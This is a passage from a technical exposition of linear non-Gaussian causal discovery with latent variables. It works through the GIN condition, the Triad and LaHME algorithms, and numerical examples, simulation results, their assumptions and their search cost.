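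The value of −1 is the same as in the earlier example of regressing X on Y when X causes Y. The latent part of X1 − X3/2 is L1 − L2/2, the residual from regressing L1 on L2. The latent part of X1 − X3 is L1 − L2, which is minus the residual from regressing L2 on L1. The GIN test thus applies DirectLiNGAM's comparison to latent variables. The measurement noise does not affect whether the combination is independent of Z, though it makes dependence harder to detect in a sample.

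GIN holds with X2 as Z and fails with X4, so L1 causes L2. There are four possible results if the latent variables have two pure measures each:

| GIN with Z = {X2} | GIN with Z = {X4} | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| holds | fails | L1 causes L2 |
| fails | holds | L2 causes L1 |
| fails | fails | L1 and L2 have a latent common cause |
| holds | holds | L1 and L2 are unconnected, or the data are Gaussian |

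### The 2020 algorithm

Xie and colleagues built an algorithm on this test for linear acyclic models that meet four assumptions:

- No observed variable causes a latent one.
- All noise terms are non-Gaussian.
- There are no arrows between observed variables.
- Any k latent variables that share the same observed children have at least 2k pure measures.

A single latent variable therefore needs two pure measures, and a pair that shares its children needs four. Methods based on tetrads need 2k + 1 for k latent variables that share children. Xie and colleagues called their requirement much milder, but one of the paper's reviewers pointed out that the difference is only one observed variable (NeurIPS, 2020).

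Xie and colleagues support the non-Gaussian assumption by citing Cramér's theorem, which implies that a sum of independent variables is exactly Gaussian only if every variable is Gaussian. This makes exact Gaussianity unlikely, but a sum can still be very close to Gaussian, in which case κ/2 is close to zero.

The algorithm first finds *causal clusters*, which are groups of observed variables with the same latent parents. It takes each pair of variables as Y and all the others as Z. If GIN holds, the pair has a single latent parent. In the example with four measures, {X1, X2} and {X3, X4} pass. {X1, X3} fails because its covariances with X2 and X4 form a block of rank 2, so no suitable ω exists. The algorithm merges overlapping pairs and sets the clustered variables aside. It then searches the remaining variables for groups of three with two latent parents, then groups of four with three,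 and so on.

The next stage puts the latent variables in causal order. A latent variable is a *root* if none of the others causes it. To test a candidate root, the algorithm places half of the candidate's measures in Z and the other half in Y, and adds measures of one other latent variable to Y. In the example, this gives Z = {X2} and Y = {X1, X3} for L1. A root passes this test against every other latent variable.

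The root may be a common cause of later latent variables, so a simple comparison between two of them can fail in both directions. Xie and colleagues illustrate the solution with a graph in which L1 and L2 share the measures X1 to X4, L3 has X5 and X6, and L4 has X7 and X8. L1 and L2 both cause L3 and L4, and L3 causes L4. The algorithm identifies {L1, L2} as the root set, then adds X1 and X2 to Y and X3 and X4 to Z in every later test. With Y = {X5, X7, X1, X2} and Z = {X6, X3, X4}, four weights are enough to cancel L1, L2 and L3, so GIN holds. If X8 replaces X6, GIN fails because both Y and Z contain L4's noise term. Together, these two results show that L3 comes before L4.

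The Triad algorithm removes the root's effect by replacing a measure of each remaining latent variable with a pseudo-residual calculated from two of the root's measures. This adds the same measurement noise to every pseudo-residual, but Cai and colleagues showed that the Triad constraints can still identify the next root.

The GIN algorithm outputs an order, which leaves some arrows undetermined. If the order is L1, L2, L3, for instance, L1 might affect L3 directly, through L2, or both.

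Each test of GIN requires checking whether ωᵀY is jointly independent of the variables in Z. Xie and colleagues check one variable at a time with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, a general test that can detect non-linear dependence, and combine the p-values with Fisher's method. Checking one variable at a time is enough in theory, because in a linear non-Gaussian model it reveals any noise term that ωᵀY shares with Z. Fisher's method assumes independent tests, but these all use the same ωᵀY, and the variables in Z are usually correlated, so the combined p-value is only approximate.

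The number of tests can also grow quickly. Sixty observed variables form 1,770 pairs, 34,220 groups of three and 487,635 groups of four. One reviewer was concerned about this growth, while another noted that the algorithm can stop early once every variable belongs to a cluster.

### Simulation results

Xie and colleagues tested the algorithm on four graphs:

- **Case 1:** L1 causes L2, and each has two measures.
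- **Case 2:** This adds two measures that depend on both latent variables, and arrows from L1 to L2's measures.
- **Case 3:** Three latent variables have three measures each.
- **Case 4:** This is the graph above with four latent variables and eight measures.

They compared the GIN algorithm with the Triad algorithm and two covariance-based algorithms, BPC and FOFC. The table gives the average share of latent variables that each algorithm missed, first with 500 samples and then with 2,000. The last column gives how often the GIN algorithm ordered the latent variables correctly.

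| Case | GIN | Triad | BPC | FOFC | Correct order, GIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.0, 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.10, 0.00 | 0.20, 0.00 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.90, 1.00 | 0.8, 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.20, 0.00 | 0.20, 0.00 | 0.10, 0.00 | 0.13, 0.50 | 0.7, 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.13, 0.03 | 0.40, 0.32 | 0.63, 0.70 | 0.90, 1.00 | 0.6, 0.9 |

The GIN algorithm most clearly outperformed the Triad algorithm in Case 4, where two latent variables share all their measures. The two algorithms ordered the latent variables equally well in Cases 1 and 3. Xie and colleagues write that GIN's ordering rate rises to 1 in all four cases, but they plot 0.9 for Case 4 with 2,000 samples.

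They also concluded from the results of BPC and FOFC that rank constraints are not enough to recover these structures. Case 1 does not support this conclusion for clusters. Its covariances distinguish the correct grouping from the wrong ones, as in the earlier numerical example, but BPC and FOFC require three pure measures for each latent variable. In Case 3, which meets this requirement, BPC missed fewer latent variables than GIN with both 500 and 1,000 samples. But neither BPC nor FOFC can find the direction between latent variables.

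Each result is an average over only ten runs. A method that fails in a quarter of runs would still succeed in all ten about 6% of the time. The simulated noise also suited the method. Each noise term was the fifth power of a uniform variable between −1 and 1, which has an excess kurtosis of about 2.8, close to that of the Laplace distribution. The coefficients were between 0.5 and 2 in absolute value, so the simulations included no weak effects.

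After reviewers asked for tests on random graphs, Xie and colleagues added some with three measures for each latent variable and 2,000 samples. Accuracy fell as the graphs grew:

| Observed variables | Latent variables | Share of latent variables missed | Correct-ordering rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| 60 | 20 | 0.15 | 0.79 |

### Teachers and stocks

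Xie and colleagues also applied the algorithm to 28 variables from Barbara Byrne's study of burnout among elementary school teachers. Three of its six clusters exactly matched factors that Byrne had proposed: classroom climate, peer support and external locus of control (the belief that outside forces determine what happens to a person). The algorithm put personal accomplishment late in the causal order, which agrees with Byrne's conclusion that other factors cause it.

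The other clusters were less convincing. One combined Byrne's measures of role conflict and decision making under a single latent variable. Another contained three observed variables with three latent parents, although the algorithm's assumptions require at least six measures for three latent variables. The true graph is unknown, so agreement with Byrne is the only check on the result.

Cai and colleagues applied the Triad algorithm to 1,331 daily returns of 14 Hong Kong stocks. It grouped three banks together and three utility companies together, but it also paired the property developer Henderson Land with the airline Cathay Pacific. The researchers expected some violations of the clustering condition in real data, so they chose the clusters that satisfied the most Triad constraints instead of requiring all of them to hold.

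### When the assumptions fail

One reviewer of the 2020 paper called purity the least realistic assumption. Purity fails if one test score directly influences another, for example because the first test gives away an answer to the second. Cai and colleagues show that the Triad algorithm may then represent the direct effect as an additional latent parent of the two variables. The output would look like a valid graph but contain a latent variable that does not exist.

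GIN can detect some arrows between observed variables if Y and Z share variables. Suppose X1 to X4 all measure one latent variable and X3 also causes X4. GIN then holds for Y = {X2, X3, X4} and Z = {X1, X3}, because a combination of Y can cancel both the latent variable and X3. The condition fails if X4 replaces X3 in Z, which shows that the arrow points from X3 to X4. Xie and colleagues left an efficient algorithm based on such tests to future work.

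In *Causal Discovery for Linear DAGs with Dependent Latent Variables via Higher-order Cumulants*, Cai, Gao and Hara (2025) ran the 2020 algorithm on six graphs that break its assumptions, with 100 runs at each of five sample sizes. On three of the graphs, it found the correct clusters in 87 to 96 runs at every sample size. It never recovered the structure among the latent variables in these graphs, as expected, because the ordering test needs two measures per cluster and some clusters have only one. On one graph with a single latent variable, the algorithm found the correct cluster in 10 runs with 1,000 samples, in 1 run with 2,000 and in none with 4,000 or more. Larger samples make the tests better at detecting the dependence that the extra arrows create, so they do not help in such cases.

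*Nonlinearity, Feedback and Uniform Consistency in Causal Structural Learning* (2023) notes that methods of this kind can still find clusters when the relations between latent variables are non-linear. For example, if X3 and X4 measure L2 linearly with coefficient 1, X3 − X4 cancels L2 regardless of how L2 was generated. The direction test, however, has to cancel L1 in a combination of X1 and X3, and no constant weight can do this if L2 is a curved function of L1 plus noise. *Causal Reasoning in the Presence of Latent Confounders via Neural ADMG Learning* (2023) compares two graphs that a Triad constraint distinguishes in the linear case and proves that neither satisfies the constraint when the relations are non-linear.

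Gaussian measurement noise is less of a problem. In the worked example, κ/2 depends only on L1 and ε2, so e1 to e4 could all be Gaussian without affecting the result. Zeng, Shimizu and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Discovery with Multi-Domain LiNGAM for Latent Factors*, showed that Triad constraints still hold in a model with Gaussian measurement noise and non-Gaussian latent noise. This let them use two pure measures per factor instead of the three that the method of Shimizu, Hoyer and Hyvärinen needs.

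The 2020 algorithm still cannot locate a latent variable such as *g* if it influences no test directly. Xie and colleagues note that earlier methods, including the Triad algorithm, would miss four of the nine latent variables in the graph from their 2024 paper.

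## Recovering a hierarchy of latent variables, 2022

The 2020 algorithm misses variables such as *g* because it needs observed children for every latent variable. *Identification of Linear Non-Gaussian Latent Hierarchical Structure* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2022) allows all the children of a latent variable to be latent. Its algorithm, Latent Hierarchical Model Estimation (LaHME), works upward in passes. The first pass finds the latent variables directly above the observed ones. The algorithm then uses one measure of each latent variable in its place and searches again one level up.

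### The minimal-hierarchy condition

Some latent variables leave no trace in the data, and no algorithm can recover them. Xie and colleagues therefore restrict the graph. In a *minimal latent hierarchical structure*, every latent variable has

- at least three neighbors, counting both parents and children
- at least two pure children, which may be latent or observed.

A variable with too few neighbors can be redundant. Suppose L1 affects L2 only through L4, with L4 = L1 + ε4 and L2 = L4 + ε2. Substituting for L4 gives L2 = L1 + (ε4 + ε2). The sum in brackets is independent of all the other noise terms and, by Cramér's theorem, non-Gaussian, so it can serve as a single noise term for L2. A graph without L4 then produces exactly the same data. L4 has only two neighbors here, L1 and L2. A third neighbor with its own measures would have provided information about L4 separate from what comes through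 L2.

When Xie and colleagues simulated data from a graph with two such intermediate variables, LaHME returned the graph without them. They concluded that the condition is necessary, but it also excludes some latent variables that have detectable effects. For example, a common cause of L1 and L2 with no parents and no other children has only two neighbors. When it is present, the GIN direction test between L1 and L2 fails in both directions, which doesn't happen when one causes the other. LaHME misses this variable because its search needs at least three variables.

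The tests require the two pure children because one supplies a measure for Y and the other a measure for Z, directly or through its descendants. Each pure child has only one latent parent, so latent variables cannot share pure children. Counting children shows that a hierarchy with p observed variables can have at most p − 2 latent ones.

A latent variable that meets the condition is still recoverable only because the model is restrictive. *On Theoretical Identifiability of Discrete Latent Causal Graphical Models* (2025) points out that without structural or parametric assumptions, we can remove a latent variable with no observed children and leave the likelihood unchanged. For example, we could remove *g* and keep the joint distribution of the broad abilities the same. The linear model does not allow this, because any dependence between the abilities must come from shared independent noise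 terms.

### A worked hierarchy

The following graph has three latent variables and six observed ones:

- L1 has the children L2, L3, X5 and X6.
- L2 has the children L3, X1 and X2.
- L3 has the children X3 and X4.

Every latent variable in this graph has two observed pure children, so the 2020 algorithm could also handle it. The graph is still large enough to need a second pass and a direction test. A later example removes the top variable's observed children.

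Let

- L2 = L1 + ε2
- L3 = L2 + 2L1 + ε3, which equals 3L1 + ε2 + ε3.

L1, ε2 and ε3 are independent and non-Gaussian, with variance 1. Each observed variable is its latent parent plus its own noise term, so that X1 = L2 + e1, X3 = L3 + e3 and X5 = L1 + e5. The latent variables then have these variances and covariances:

| | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| L2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| L3 | 3 | 4 | 11 |

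The covariance of two different observed variables equals the covariance of their parents. It is 4 for X1 and X3. For X1 and X2, which share the parent L2, it is the variance of L2, which is 2.

L1, L2 and L3 form a triangle, with an arrow between each pair. The covariance-based condition that Ng and colleagues use for hierarchies excludes triangles. A triangle can fit any covariances among its three variables in any of the six possible causal orders, so we cannot infer the order from the covariances. *Identification of Nonlinear Latent Hierarchical Models* (2023) also excludes triangles, and notes that the 2022 method can handle them, but only with strong assumptions about linearity, non-Gaussianity and the structure of the graph.

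### The first pass

LaHME keeps an *active set* of variables to group, initially X1 to X6. It takes each of the 15 pairs as Y and the other four variables as Z, and checks whether GIN holds.

For Y = {X1, X2}, both variables have covariances 4, 4, 1 and 1 with X3, X4, X5 and X6, so the surrogate combination is X1 − X2. This equals e1 − e2 and is independent of Z. The pairs {X3, X4} and {X5, X6} pass in the same way. The arrow from L2 to L3 doesn't affect these results, because each pair depends on the other variables only through its single parent.

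For Y = {X1, X3}, X1 has covariances 2, 4, 1 and 1 with X2, X4, X5 and X6, and X3 has covariances 4, 11, 3 and 3 with the same variables. These two sets of covariances are not proportional, so no linear combination of X1 and X3 is uncorrelated with all of Z, and GIN fails. It fails for the same reason for the other eleven pairs with different parents.

The algorithm next determines how many latent variables the clusters represent. Two clusters that contain only pure children share a parent if every pair drawn from their union passes the test with all the other active variables as Z. {X1, X3} has already failed, so {X1, X2} and {X3, X4} have different parents.

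The rule is different for an impure cluster, in which some members cause others. These members share noise that does not come from their common parent. If some of them were in Y and others in Z, a test could fail even when the two clusters had the same parent. LaHME therefore leaves the impure cluster's members that are not in Y out of Z as well.

The first pass ends with three latent variables, one for each pair. We label them L1, L2 and L3. The algorithm has not yet determined how they are connected.

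### Why an observed variable can stand in for a latent one

LaHME now replaces the six observed variables in the active set with L1, L2 and L3. It has no values for these latent variables, so it uses the values of X5, X1 and X3 instead.

To see why this works, let X = λV + n stand in for a latent variable V, where n is independent of every other variable in the test. If V belongs to Y, replacing it with X multiplies its covariances with Z by λ, and dividing its weight in the surrogate combination by λ compensates for this. The combination then differs from the original only by a multiple of n. Since Z does not contain n, the combination shares the same noise terms with Z as before, and by the Darmois–Skitovich theorem the GIN test gives the same result.

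If V belongs to Z, the replacement multiplies one of the equations for the weights by λ, so their solution does not change. The extra noise is in Z and does not appear in the combination, so the test result is again unaffected.

The argument fails if the same measure represents a latent variable on both sides. Suppose Y = {L2, L3, L1} and Z = {L2, L1}. The test passes with the correct stand-ins, which are X1, X3 and X5 for Y, and X2 and X6 for Z. If X1 replaced X2 in Z and e1 had variance 1, the surrogate combination would be 2X3 − X1 − 5X5. This combination contains ε2 and −e1, and X1 contains ε2 and e1, so the test would fail because of measurement noise alone.

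In their 2022 proposition, Xie and colleagues state only that any variable in the relevant cluster can replace the latent variable. Their 2024 successor paper makes explicit that if a latent variable appears in both Y and Z, each side needs its own pure observed descendants.

A stand-in can also be several levels below the variable it represents. If X is a measure of verbal ability, and verbal ability depends on *g*, then X equals a multiple of *g* plus noise from verbal ability and from the measure itself. X can represent *g* as long as the other side of the independence test has no other measure of verbal ability. But the further down the stand-in is, the more noise it contains, and the harder it is to detect dependence in a finite sample.

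### The second pass

The active set {L1, L2, L3} has three pairs. The table gives the tests with their stand-ins and omits the noise terms of the observed variables, which never appear on both sides.

| Y | Z | Surrogate combination | Its latent part | Latent part of Z | GIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1, X3 (for L2, L3) | X5 (for L1) | 3X1 − X3 | 2ε2 − ε3 | L1 | holds |
| X1, X5 (for L2, L1) | X3 (for L3) | 3X1 − 4X5 | −L1 + 3ε2 | 3L1 + ε2 + ε3 | fails |
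| X3, X5 (for L3, L1) | X1 (for L2) | X3 − 4X5 | −L1 + ε2 + ε3 | L1 + ε2 | fails |

When Y has two variables and Z has one, some combination of the variables in Y is always uncorrelated with Z, so covariances alone cannot separate the three rows. But only the first combination shares no noise terms with Z, so L2 and L3 form a cluster.

The parent of this cluster could be a new latent variable or one that the algorithm has already found. To check whether it is L1, LaHME puts L1's known children, X5 and X6, back into the active set in place of L1. It then takes one of them together with a member of the new cluster as Y, and the other as Z. With Z = {X6}, there are two tests:

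- For Y = {X5, X1}, the combination is X5 − X1 = −ε2 + e5 − e1.
- For Y = {X5, X3}, the combination is 3X5 − X3 = −ε2 − ε3 + 3e5 − e3.

Neither shares a noise term with X6 = L1 + e6, so both tests pass. They also pass with X5 and X6 swapped. L2 and L3 are therefore children of L1. If L2 and L3 had a separate parent that also caused L1, X5 and X6 would both contain L1's own noise term, and the combination could not cancel both that term and the separate parent's influence.

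The second pass has introduced no new latent variable, so the upward search ends.

### Ordering L2 and L3

The remaining task is to find the arrows among L1's children. Comparing L2 and L3 directly would fail in both directions because L1 is a common cause of both.

Like the 2020 algorithm, LaHME accounts for L1 by adding one of its measures to each side. To test whether L2 comes before L3, it uses Y = {X1, X3, X5} and Z = {X2, X6}. Let the weights of X1, X3 and X5 be w1, w3 and w5. The combination must be uncorrelated with both members of Z:

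- for X2, 2w1 + 4w3 + w5 = 0
- for X6, w1 + 3w3 + w5 = 0.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives w1 = −w3. Setting w3 to 1 gives w1 = −1 and w5 = −2, so the surrogate combination is

X3 − X1 − 2X5 = ε3 + e3 − e1 − 2e5.

The latent part of the combination is L3 − L2 − 2L1, which is L3's own noise term. X2 contains L1, ε2 and e2, and X6 contains L1 and e6. The combination contains none of these terms, so GIN holds.

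The weights also match the equation for L3, where L2 has coefficient 1 and L1 has coefficient 2. More generally, let L3 = bL2 + cL1 + ε3, and let λ1, λ3 and λ5 be the coefficients of X1, X3 and X5 on their latent parents. The surrogate combination is X3/λ3 − bX1/λ1 − cX5/λ5, up to scale.

To test the opposite order, LaHME keeps the same Y and replaces X2 with X4, so that Z = {X4, X6}. The equations become

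- for X4, 4w1 + 11w3 + 3w5 = 0
- for X6, w1 + 3w3 + w5 = 0.

With w3 equal to 1, the solution is w1 = −2 and w5 = −1. The surrogate combination is

X3 − 2X1 − X5 = −ε2 + ε3 + e3 − 2e1 − e5.

This combination does not contain L1, so it is independent of X6. But X4 = 3L1 + ε2 + ε3 + e4 contains both ε2 and ε3. Their contributions to the covariance, −1 and 1, cancel, but the combination still depends on X4, so GIN fails. If ε2 and ε3 both have fourth cumulant κ, the joint cumulant of two copies of the combination and two copies of X4 is 2κ.

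GIN holds with X2 and fails with X4, so L2 comes before L3. The same two tests show that the cluster is impure. If neither L2 nor L3 caused the other, their roles would be symmetrical, and replacing X2 with X4 could not change whether GIN holds.

If a cluster has more members, LaHME finds one root after another, as the 2020 algorithm does, and treats each as another common cause alongside L1.

### Removing unnecessary arrows

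The 2020 algorithm finds only a causal order, but LaHME also determines the arrows. It draws an arrow from each variable in an impure cluster to every variable later in the cluster's causal order, then removes the unnecessary arrows. In the worked graph, the cluster has only two variables, and the direction tests have already shown that L2 affects L3.

Now add a fourth latent variable, L4 = L1 + L3 + ε4, with measures X7 and X8. The order in the cluster is L2, L3, L4, and the algorithm draws an arrow from L2 to L4 that should not be there. If all of L2's influence on L4 passes through L3, then L1 and L3 together account for the whole dependence between L2 and L4. This produces a rank constraint:

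| | X7 (L4) | X4 (L3) | X6 (L1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 (L2) | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| X3 (L3) | 14 | 11 | 3 |
| X5 (L1) | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The first column is the sum of the other two, so the rank is 2, the number of variables in {L1, L3}. LaHME therefore removes the arrow from L2 to L4. If L2 had a direct effect on L4, the rank would be 3 and LaHME would keep the arrow.

The test has to compare two separate groups of measures, as in the table. Xie and colleagues state the rule in terms of the correlation matrix of all these measures together. Taken literally, this would not work, because that matrix always has full rank when each variable has its own noise.

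### A top level without observed children

The method's main advance is handling hierarchies in which no observed variable depends directly on the top latent variable. Suppose *g* affects verbal ability, reasoning and speed, and two test scores measure each ability. The first pass finds the three abilities, and the second uses one score as a proxy for each.

If Y is a verbal score and a reasoning score and Z is a speed score, the combination of the Y scores that is uncorrelated with Z cancels *g*. This leaves only noise specific to verbal ability, reasoning and the two tests, so GIN holds. GIN also holds for the other two pairs, and LaHME merges the three pairs into one cluster.

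The common parent might still be one of the three abilities. If it were verbal ability, a verbal score and a reasoning score would pass the test with the other verbal score as Z. When *g* is a separate variable, the test fails because both verbal scores contain verbal ability's own noise. LaHME then adds a new latent variable above all three abilities.

In the earlier Leiter-3 example, covariances could not distinguish models with *g* from models without it. The GIN tests add a requirement that data could violate. For instance, if verbal ability also influenced reasoning, the pair of verbal ability and speed would fail the GIN test with reasoning as Z.

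The minimal-hierarchy condition requires *g* to have at least three neighbors. Because *g* has no parents and no tests of its own, these neighbors must all be broad abilities, so there must be at least three broad abilities.

In larger graphs, the algorithm may identify the children of one latent variable in different passes. Xie and colleagues work through an example with fifteen observed variables and nine latent ones. The first pass finds six latent variables and leaves two observed variables ungrouped, because their only pure siblings are latent. The second pass pairs each with a latent sibling and introduces the last three latent variables, including the top one. The top variable has only two known children until the third pass finds two more clusters and attaches both to it.

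### The identifiability theorem

Xie and colleagues proved that LaHME recovers the whole graph, including every latent variable and the direction of every arrow, if the following assumptions hold:

- Each variable is a linear function of its parents plus a noise term.
- The noise terms are independent, continuous and non-Gaussian.
- The graph has no cycles.
- Observed variables have only latent parents and no children.
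- The distribution is faithful to the graph.
- Every latent variable has at least three neighbors and two pure children.
- Every independence test and rank test gives the correct answer.

*Faithfulness* means that every independence in the data results from the structure of the graph, not from coefficients that happen to cancel. Suppose the direct effect of L1 on L3 were −1 instead of 2. L1 would also raise L3 by 1 through L2, so the two effects would cancel and leave L3 = ε2 + ε3, which is independent of L1. The first pass would still find the correct clusters. In the second pass, however, both {L1, L2} and {L2, L3} would satisfy the test, because X5 alone would be independent of X3. The algorithm could not detect that {L1, L2} did so only because the effects cancelled.

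The rank test requires a stronger assumption, which Xie and colleagues stated in 2024 as *rank faithfulness*: every rank constraint in the covariances follows from the graph. Changing the direct effect of L1 on L3 to 1 would violate it. The covariance of L1 and L2 would then be the same as if L3 explained all of it, although in the graph L3 is their effect. The non-Gaussian noise terms would still make L1 and L2 dependent given L3, so the violation involves only the covariances. An exact cancellation is unlikely, but near-cancellations cause similar errors in finite samples.

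The assumption of perfect tests holds only with infinite data. With finite data, any test can go wrong, and later passes build on the results of earlier ones. If the first pass puts two measures in the wrong cluster, one of them may become the stand-in for a latent variable that does not exist. The theorem guarantees the correct result as the sample grows, but it doesn't specify how large a sample is needed for a reliable result.

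Purity is still a demanding assumption, as it was in 2020. Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Independent Component Analysis for Estimating Causal Structure with Latent Variables*, warn that existing approaches may become invalid when such assumptions fail. Li, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Recovery of Causal Graph Involving Latent Variables via Homologous Surrogates*, introduced homologous surrogates, which remove the need for pure children. *Efficient and Trustworthy Causal Discovery with Latent Variables and Complex Relations* (2025) keeps an assumption about pure children, but its algorithm can raise an error signal if the assumption does not hold, whereas LaHME would return a graph anyway.

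LaHME also assumes that one latent variable is enough to explain each cluster. The 2024 successor removes this restriction by allowing several latent parents.

### The cost of searching over subsets

LaHME begins each pass by testing pairs. If some variables remain ungrouped, it tries groups of three, then four, and so on. It accepts a group only if every pair within it satisfies GIN with the variables outside the group as Z. Larger groups are necessary because an impure cluster may contain no pair that passes. In the version of the worked graph with L4, each pair from {L2, L3, L4} fails when the third variable is in Z, because the pair shares noise with that variable and no single combination of the pair can cancel it. The pairs satisfy GIN only when Z contains L1 alone, so the algorithm has to test the three variables as a group.

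The members of a pure cluster already pass the test in pairs, so as a shortcut LaHME labels every cluster it first finds at size three or more as impure.

The number of groups grows exponentially with the number of active variables. Fifteen active variables form 105 pairs, but searching groups of every size up to fourteen would take 860,055 GIN tests. Each test requires a separate independence check for every variable in Z. Xie and colleagues give a worst-case complexity proportional to Rp!, where R is the depth of the graph and p is the number of observed variables. Counting the tests directly gives a much lower figure, on the order of p²2ᵖ for each pass, which is still too many for a large set of variables. Ordering the latent variables takes much less computation, which grows with the number of impure clusters and the square of the size of the largest.

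LaHME rarely has to search this widely if most latent variables have two pure observed children, because the first pass then groups most variables as pairs and removes them from the active set. Xie and colleagues timed the algorithm on three graphs with 10,000 samples each:

| Observed variables | Latent variables | Depth | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 35 seconds |
| 12 | 10 | 4 | 265 seconds |
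| 24 | 22 | 5 | 2,486 seconds |

The paper's column heading must have the observed and latent counts reversed, because the minimal-hierarchy condition requires more observed variables than latent ones. Each graph has as many latent variables as the condition allows. Doubling the number of observed variables multiplied the running time by seven to ten, which is far from the worst case and suggests that the search seldom went beyond small groups. At that rate of growth, 1,000 observed variables would take several years.

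## Comparison with rank constraints, 2022–2024

LaHME can make many of its decisions without non-Gaussian data. In its first pass over the worked hierarchy, the covariances alone ruled out twelve of the fifteen pairs, but in the second pass only the independence tests could identify the correct pair. Rank constraints use only covariances, so comparing them with GIN shows which parts of a hierarchy can be recovered only with non-Gaussian noise.

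### The two parts of a GIN test

The first part of a GIN test, whether a suitable ω exists, depends only on the rank of the cross-covariance matrix of Y and Z. This part is uninformative if Y has more variables than Z, because a suitable ω then always exists.

The second part of the generalized independent noise condition requires ωᵀY to be independent of Z. The choice of ω already makes their covariances zero, so a test of independence must use higher-order statistics.

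Gaussian data always pass the second part of GIN, because zero covariance then implies independence, so for such data GIN is just a rank constraint. Xie and colleagues (2024) conclude that Gaussian data always satisfy GIN, but this assumes that a suitable ω exists. In the example with two latent variables and four measures, none exists for Y = {X1, X3} and Z = {X2, X4}, so GIN fails even for Gaussian data.

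Many real datasets may have some Gaussian noise terms and some non-Gaussian ones. In *Identification of Linear Latent Variable Model with Arbitrary Distribution*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2022) worked out when the direction between two latent variables is still identifiable. They assume that each latent variable has at least two pure measures and that the researcher knows which measures belong to it. The direction is then identifiable if either latent variable has non-Gaussian noise of its own. It is also identifiable if one of them inherits non-Gaussian noise from an ancestor, unless their common causes fully account for that noise.

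The worked hierarchy, in which L1 causes L2 and L3 and L2 also causes L3, shows why common causes matter. Suppose that L1 is non-Gaussian but the noise terms ε2 and ε3 are Gaussian. The test of the wrong order, L3 before L2, cancels L1 and leaves −ε2 + ε3 in the surrogate combination. X4 contains ε2 + ε3, which is uncorrelated with −ε2 + ε3 and, because both are Gaussian, independent of it, so the wrong order passes. If L1 affected L3 only through L2, the test would not have to cancel L1. L2 would carry L1's non-Gaussian noise, and the wrong order would fail.

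### Why GIN can find directions

Each trek between Y and Z has a *Y side*, the path from its source to Y, and a *Z side*, the path from its source to Z. The source belongs to both.

*A Versatile Causal Discovery Framework to Allow Causally-Related Hidden Variables* gives the general form of Sullivant and colleagues' theorem. It uses two sets of variables such that every trek between Y and Z is blocked on its Y side by the first set or on its Z side by the second. The rank of the covariance block between Y and Z is the smallest possible total size of two such sets, provided that no coefficients happen to cancel.

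GIN allows blocking only on the Y side. Xie and colleagues proved that, under rank faithfulness, GIN holds exactly when there is a set S with these properties:

- S has at most |Y| − 1 variables, and no more than Z has.
- Every trek between Y and Z passes through S on its Y side.
- No variable in Y, unless it is itself in S, is an ancestor of a variable in S.
- The covariances between S and Z have rank |S|, and so do those between S and Y.

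The second property explains the independence. Suppose a trek passes through S only on its Z side. The noise of its source then reaches Y without going through S, so cancelling S leaves that noise in Y. The noise also reaches Z, which makes the surrogate combination dependent on Z.

Limiting S to |Y| − 1 variables leaves enough weights to cancel it. S can contain observed as well as latent variables, and Y and Z can overlap. The 2020 version of the criterion did not allow arrows between observed variables, but this one does. For example, in the chain X1 → X2 → X3 with no latent variables, GIN holds for Y = {X2, X3} and Z = {X1}, with S = {X2}.

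Now take L1 → L2 again, where X1 and X2 measure L1, X3 and X4 measure L2, and Y = {X1, X3}.

| | Z = {X2} | Z = {X4} |
|---|---|---|
| Trek from X1 | X1 ← L1 → X2 | X1 ← L1 → L2 → X4 |
| Shortest trek from X3 | X3 ← L2 ← L1 → X2 | X3 ← L2 → X4 |
| Latent variable on the Y side of both | L1 | none |
| Latent variable on the Z side of both | L1 | L2 |
| Rank of the block | 1 | 1 |
| GIN | holds | fails |

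When Z is X4, L2 lies on both treks, but it is on the Z side of the trek from X1, so the rank is 1 but GIN does not hold. Reversing the arrow between L1 and L2 would swap the GIN results for X2 and X4 without changing either rank.

Swapping Y and Z transposes the covariance block, so its rank stays the same. But the result of a GIN test can change, because the test uses a combination of the variables in Y only.

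### An arrow between two measures

The earlier discussion of failed assumptions mentioned that GIN can detect an arrow from X3 to X4 when both measure the same latent variable. A numerical version shows that covariances cannot determine this arrow's direction. Let L and the noise terms e1 to e4 have variance 1, and let

- X1 = L + e1
- X2 = L + e2
- X3 = 2L + e3
- X4 = L + X3 + e4, which equals 3L + e3 + e4.

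A model with the arrow reversed has exactly the same covariances. It keeps the equations for X1 and X2 and uses

- X4 = 3L + f4
- X3 = L/2 + X4/2 + f3,

where f4 has variance 2 and f3 has variance 1/2. In both models, X3 has variance 5, X4 has variance 11 and their covariance is 7. Every rank is therefore the same as well.

The GIN tests use Y = {X2, X3, X4}. With Z = {X1, X3}, the weights w2, w3 and w4 must satisfy

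- w2 + 2w3 + 3w4 = 0
- 2w2 + 5w3 + 7w4 = 0.

The solution, up to scale, is X4 − X3 − X2. With Z = {X1, X4}, the second equation becomes 3w2 + 7w3 + 11w4 = 0, and the solution is X2 − 2X3 + X4. The weights depend only on covariances, so they are the same for both models. The noise terms in the combinations are different:

| Arrow | X4 − X3 − X2, with Z = {X1, X3} | X2 − 2X3 + X4, with Z = {X1, X4} |
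|---|---|---|
| X3 → X4 | e4 − e2: GIN holds | e2 − e3 + e4: GIN fails |
| X4 → X3 | f4/2 − f3 − e2: GIN fails | e2 − 2f3: GIN holds |

The combination shares e3 and e4 with X4 in the upper right cell, and f3 and f4 with X3 in the lower left. In both cases, the shared terms' contributions to the covariance cancel, but the dependence remains if at least one shared term is non-Gaussian.

A second latent variable affecting only X3 and X4 could also produce these covariances. Both GIN tests would then fail, because three weights cannot cancel the two latent variables and the noise of the measure in Z.

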